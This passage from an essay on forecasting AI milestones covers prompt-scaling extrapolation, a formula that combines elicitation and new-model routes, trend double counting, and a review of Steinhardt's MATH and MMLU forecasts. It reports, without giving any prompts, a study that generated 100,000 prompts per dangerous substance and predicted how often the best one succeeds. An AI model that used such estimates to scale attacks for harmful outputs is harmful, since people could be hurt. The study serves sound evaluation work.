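For example, suppose someone tests 1,000 prompts. The best one works 1% of the time and the tenth best works 0.1% of the time. The tenth-best prompt is roughly what the best of 100 would be, so going from 100 to 1,000 prompts raised the best success rate from 0.1% to 1%. On a scale of powers of ten, that is from −3 to −2, which cuts the distance from certainty by a third. The formula assumes that every further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third:

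| Number of prompts | Predicted success rate of the best one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

(This example uses only two points to keep the arithmetic simple. Real data would be noisier, which is why the method uses ten.)

Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the best of 90,000, the prediction was correct to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of predictions were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities being predicted were extremely small, because each was the chance of one exact sentence.

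They also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling many answers to each prompt and checking for a key word. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. In the main test, it underestimated how well the best prompt would do only about a third of the time. A forecaster using it to estimate a latent ability should therefore expect the answer to be somewhat too high more often than too low.

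The method needs some successes, because a measured success rate of zero has no usable score. When fewer than ten prompts had any successes, Jones and colleagues sampled 500 answers per prompt instead of 100. For an unsolved mathematical problem, even 500 answers would often include no successes.

It also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. In the main experiments, one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction, so the larger set just had more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when people study the failures and change their approach, as a good prompt engineer does.

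On ARC, Berman found that different ways of telling the model to reason gave roughly the same results, so someone who tested 1,000 such rewordings and extrapolated to a million would probably have predicted only a small improvement. But Greenblatt's program got more than four times ChatGPT's score on the same leaderboard by having the model write thousands of programs, run them and correct the most promising ones. Testing more rewordings would not have uncovered that method, so forecasters have to estimate the chance of its discovery from who is searching and how many different approaches they are likely to try.

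## Combining the estimates into one probability

A milestone can be reached before a deadline if somebody finds a better method for an existing model, or if a developer builds a new model that can do the task. A forecaster who has estimated these separately has to combine them into one probability.

### Two routes to "yes"

The first route needs three things to go right:

- e is the chance that a current model has the ability.
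- f is the chance that someone finds a working method in time, given that the ability exists. With a constant discovery rate, this is 1 − exp(−λT).
- r is the chance that somebody then shows the result in a way that counts under the rules.

Let n be the chance that a new model produces a qualifying result before the deadline. If the two routes are independent, the question resolves "no" only when both fail, so:

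chance of "yes" = 1 − (1 − e·f·r)(1 − n)

Suppose e is 0.4, f is 0.5, r is 0.8 and n is 0.25. The first route has a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% chance of success, and the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.84 × 0.75 = 37%. A forecaster who considered only new models would have answered 25%.

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Total | Higher value | Total |
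|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.4 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.8 | 49% |
| f | 0.5 | 0.25 | 31% | 1 | 49% |
| r | 0.8 | 0.4 | 31% | 1 | 40% |
| n | 0.25 | 0.125 | 27% | 0.5 | 58% |

An error in n changes the total most. Raising n by 10 percentage points adds about 8 points to the total, while the same increase in e adds 3 points, in f about 2, and in r 1.5. But forecasters are often much less sure of e than of n. If e could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, f from 0.25 to 0.75, r from 0.6 to 0.95 and n from 0.15 to 0.4, the total could be anywhere from 18% to 66%. So this calculation alone isn't a good reason to disagree with a market price of 35%.

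The first route matters most when the deadline is close. If n is 0.9 because the question allows three more years, a 16% chance of success by the first route adds only 1.6 percentage points to the combined probability.

Each of the three chances assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If a forecaster sets f by counting how often people announce new methods for tasks of this kind, that count already includes tasks that no current model could do, so multiplying it by e applies the same discount twice. The new-model route also needs its own allowance for the rules, and n should assume that people will use the new model with the best prompts and tools they have by then.

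### When both routes depend on the same thing

The routes are rarely independent, because a task that turns out to be easier than expected helps both of them. This lowers the total. The chance that at least one route succeeds is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both do:

chance of "yes" = 16% + 25% − chance that both succeed

If the two routes are independent, both succeed 4% of the time, which gives the 37% chance above that at least one succeeds. Now suppose the task is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the first route has a 30% chance and the second 45%. If it is hard, the chances are 2% and 5%. The averages are still 16% and 25%, but both routes now succeed about 7% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%.

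If the first route succeeds only when the second does too, the total probability is 25%. If the two never succeed together, it is 41%. The routes can come close to never succeeding together when people leave the old model for a new one, as with the market on GPT-4 and ARC.

In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, from July 2022, Steinhardt combined two estimates to get the chance of no significant progress on MATH over the following year. He counted six major language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year, which gives an exp(−1.7) = 18% chance of none in the next year. For papers specifically about mathematics he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two kinds of paper appeared independently, the chance of seeing neither would be 6%. Steinhardt used 12%, because a quiet year for one kind would probably be a quiet year for the other, and because a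 new paper might not report a MATH score or might leave out some of Minerva's methods.

### Counting the same gain twice

The main objection to adding the first route is double counting. A trend in past records already includes the usual gains from better elicitation, so an n based on that trend includes them too.

Suppose extending the trend in a benchmark's record gives a 40% chance of reaching the threshold in time. A forecaster who enters this as n and keeps the 16% for the first route gets 1 − 0.84 × 0.6, or 50%. Most of the extra 10 points come from double-counting methods that the trend already assumes people will find. If the forecaster instead estimates n from a series of models in one fixed setup and gets 0.3, the formula gives 41%, close to the trend's 40%.

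Few capability trends come from testing every model with the same setup. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which describes the index's method, notes that the results it took from outside sources generally didn't use the same scaffold for every model. Starace points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. A rising trend in such scores therefore reflects both better models and changes in how much work people put into each one.

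The tests also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the records, because evaluation protocols had changed over time and new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the same scale. For example, Epoch AI found an error rate of 43% in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers. It now rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%, which turns a 40% into about 70%. A forecaster who draws one line through scores from both versions could mistake the correction for a sudden improvement in the models.

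The simplest way to avoid double counting is to leave out the first route and forecast from the trend in records alone. A forecaster who still wants to add something should check whether better elicitation raises the scores behind the trend. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) did this for METR's own trend and, as described above, found no clear gain from either product. METR's earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't found a major improvement either.

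METR's researcher thought the Codex scaffold might work much better with GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 made for it, than with plain GPT-5, but doubted that switching to Codex would more than double the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that time horizons double every four to five months, so even a full doubling would bring a milestone forward by less than half a year. The measured gain was about zero. A forecaster extending METR's trend should add little or nothing for a better coding scaffold.

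### When a separate premium is justified

A premium here is the probability a forecaster adds to a trend forecast to account for methods the trend doesn't include. One good reason to add it is that few people have tried the task. When Steinhardt's group looked at the history of other benchmarks, they often saw a huge gain almost immediately and slower progress afterwards. On one benchmark, the record rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took another four months to pass 90%. A forecaster should leave room for a jump like that before the first serious attempts, but shouldn't expect another of the same size once it has happened.

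A score near zero is another reason, because there is hardly any trend to count twice. It also makes a straight line misleading. Ho and colleagues model a score like this:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark's problems are of similar difficulty. Suppose a model scores 1% and α(C − D) rises by 2 every year. Its scores in the next three years will be 7%, 36% and 80%. Someone who drew a straight line through the 1% and 7% scores would expect 13% in the second year instead of 36%.

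Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, since nearly all the scores on them come from the flat beginning of the curve. But scores can rise steeply on this curve without any hidden ability. A low score is a reason to be unsure about the date, and the evidence for e still has to come from tests such as repeated sampling.

Expecting the steep part of the curve can also lead to an overestimate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, this expectation was one reason some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted about 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI thought the argument was broadly right and found it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

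A premium also makes sense if the question allows a stronger setup than the ones behind the trend. If every past score came from a model without tools and the question allows Python, extending the trend leaves out whatever Python adds. The forecaster should measure that gain on a current model, since gains measured on older models can be far too large. If instead the past records came from the best of several attempts and the question allows only one, the forecaster should adjust the forecast downward.

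### Tasks that AI can't do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but works badly for tasks it can't do at all. Much of the evidence is a list of past mistakes. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013, in an influential study of which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

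Erdil instead starts from the human brain. Roughly 10²⁴ operations of training are enough to learn what a person knows, if the learning algorithm is as good as the brain's. Evolution found that algorithm using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the number of operations needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between what developers have used and 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 factors of ten left. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of them, which gives a 3/15 = 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model could be wrong, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution didn't.

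The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that all those factors of ten are equally likely, and it helps little with a question that closes in six months and covers only one benchmark. It also supports raising n but not e. Erdil attributes the abilities missing from Ng's table to larger models and better algorithms, and no prompt would have got a 2016 system to write working software. Human ability to do a task is evidence that some future AI could do it, but it is almost no evidence about whether a current model can.

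Trend extrapolation has a better record than these examples suggest. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median of a group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that these medians beat a rule that extended the current trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation has also done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, and gives the example of Moore's law for computer chips. It also warns that extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and suggests checking whether several independent trends agree.

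The two sides are mostly talking about different tasks. Erdil accepts extrapolation where AI already has some competence, and many of the tournament's questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. Erdil's objection to extrapolation applied to MATH in 2021, when the best score was 6.9%. A year later the best score was 50.3%, and it was reasonable to extrapolate the trend.

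### Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023

In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the best MATH score by 30 June 2023. He listed possible sources of improvement and put a size on each one. A year later, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he estimated what each had actually contributed (all figures are in percentage points):

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
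|---|---|---|
| Choosing among answers better than majority voting does | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0, because the gain didn't count |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematical data | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better-trained version of PaLM | 4, if someone built it | 4, from GPT-4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if someone built it | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

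Some of the 2022 figures came from simple calculations. On at least 68% of problems, the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva reached the correct answer with sound reasoning in at least one of its 256 attempts. That was 25 points above its majority-vote score, so a perfect way of choosing among the answers would have added at least 25 points. Steinhardt judged that PaLM's improved training was worth about as much as making the model four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points, so a fourfold increase would add 4 or 5 if each doubling adds the same amount.

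Some of the improvements on the list might not happen, so Steinhardt estimated the total gain instead of adding them up. He thought a gain above 14 points was easy to imagine, one above 21 fairly plausible and one above 28 not out of the question. He made these the 25th, 50th and 80th percentiles, assuming that a large organisation tried to improve the score. The median gain of 21 points would bring the 2023 score to 71%.

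He then extrapolated the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that pace it would reach 85% in another year. Progress on other benchmarks had slowed after a big early gain, so he assumed 60% of that pace and again got 71%. He combined these estimates by intuition, looked at the Metaculus forecast of 74%, and settled on a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

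The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The slowed-down trend had come within 2 points of that result without using a list of methods, though it depended on a guess about how much progress would slow. Progress actually slowed to about 55% of its earlier pace.

The list was most useful for showing where the reasoning went wrong. Steinhardt had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data, and that a new model could be worse in some respects. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported the 69.6% in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They gave GPT-4 much less extra mathematical training than Minerva had received, using a collection of 1.5 billion tokens, while Minerva trained on 26 billion.

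The review's own figures are rough. They add up to 18 points, and the real gain was 19.3. The largest, 8 points for better chain of thought, is for fine-tuning GPT-4 on its own correct solutions. Lightman and colleagues did this only to make the model write one step per line, and they didn't report how much it raised the score. Steinhardt took the 8 points from a different study, in which a similar technique raised another model's score on easier word problems from 74% to 82%.

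The other figures look plausible. Steinhardt's estimates for the new model, minus the point for less mathematical training, come to 10 points. With one answer per problem, GPT-4's first published score was 42.5% and Minerva's was 33.6%, a difference of about 9 points.

The second route in the formula settled the question, with some additional elicitation. But the best method on Steinhardt's list would have worked through the first route. He guessed that the largest Minerva could produce a right answer to about 80% of the problems, so a good enough method for selecting the right answer could have beaten 69.6% without a new model.

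Lightman and colleagues found such a method for GPT-4. They trained a second model to estimate the chance that each step of a solution was correct, multiplied these chances, and submitted the solution with the highest product. This raised GPT-4's score to 78.2% on 500 test problems. Steinhardt's rules excluded this result because the training data included the other 4,500 problems in the MATH test set. The eligible score, 69.6%, came from ordinary majority voting.

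The gain was still real. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, released too late to be in GPT-4's original training data, the new method scored 72.9%, compared with 61.3% for majority voting. The ability existed and people found the method in time, so e and f both held, but r did not.

Steinhardt's list for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, included a gain that needed no new discovery. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which made up a third of the exam's subjects. Using the better model for each part would have given about 74.2%. Different companies owned the two models, and Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would combine the models' strengths in a new one. The Hypermind crowd's median forecast at the time was only 72.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, somewhat above Steinhardt's median of 82%.

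### Signs of a bad estimate

A forecaster who tries one prompt, sees it fail and sets e to zero overreacts. In the worked example, this lowers the total from 37% to 25%. If a single prompt had a 10% chance of drawing out the ability, its failure should lower e only from 0.4 to 0.375, and the total to 36%.

The opposite mistake is to add a premium when you can't name anyone who might look for the method. Setting f at 0.5 for a deadline six months away implies a discovery rate of about 0.12 per month. If the task has no prize, no public argument and no company with a reason to care, the rate might be 0.01. Then f is about 6% and the total is 26%, which leaves almost no premium.

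In a forecast of a score, the ends of the range need as much care as the middle. Early in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. Including a line for "other" in a list like Steinhardt's helps widen the range, because companies may use unreported training tricks that nobody can list in advance.

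Small differences at the top of the range can matter. In their final forecasts for 2024, the tournament's AI experts had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. By August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, which had seen another year of progress, gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed 95% and a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%.
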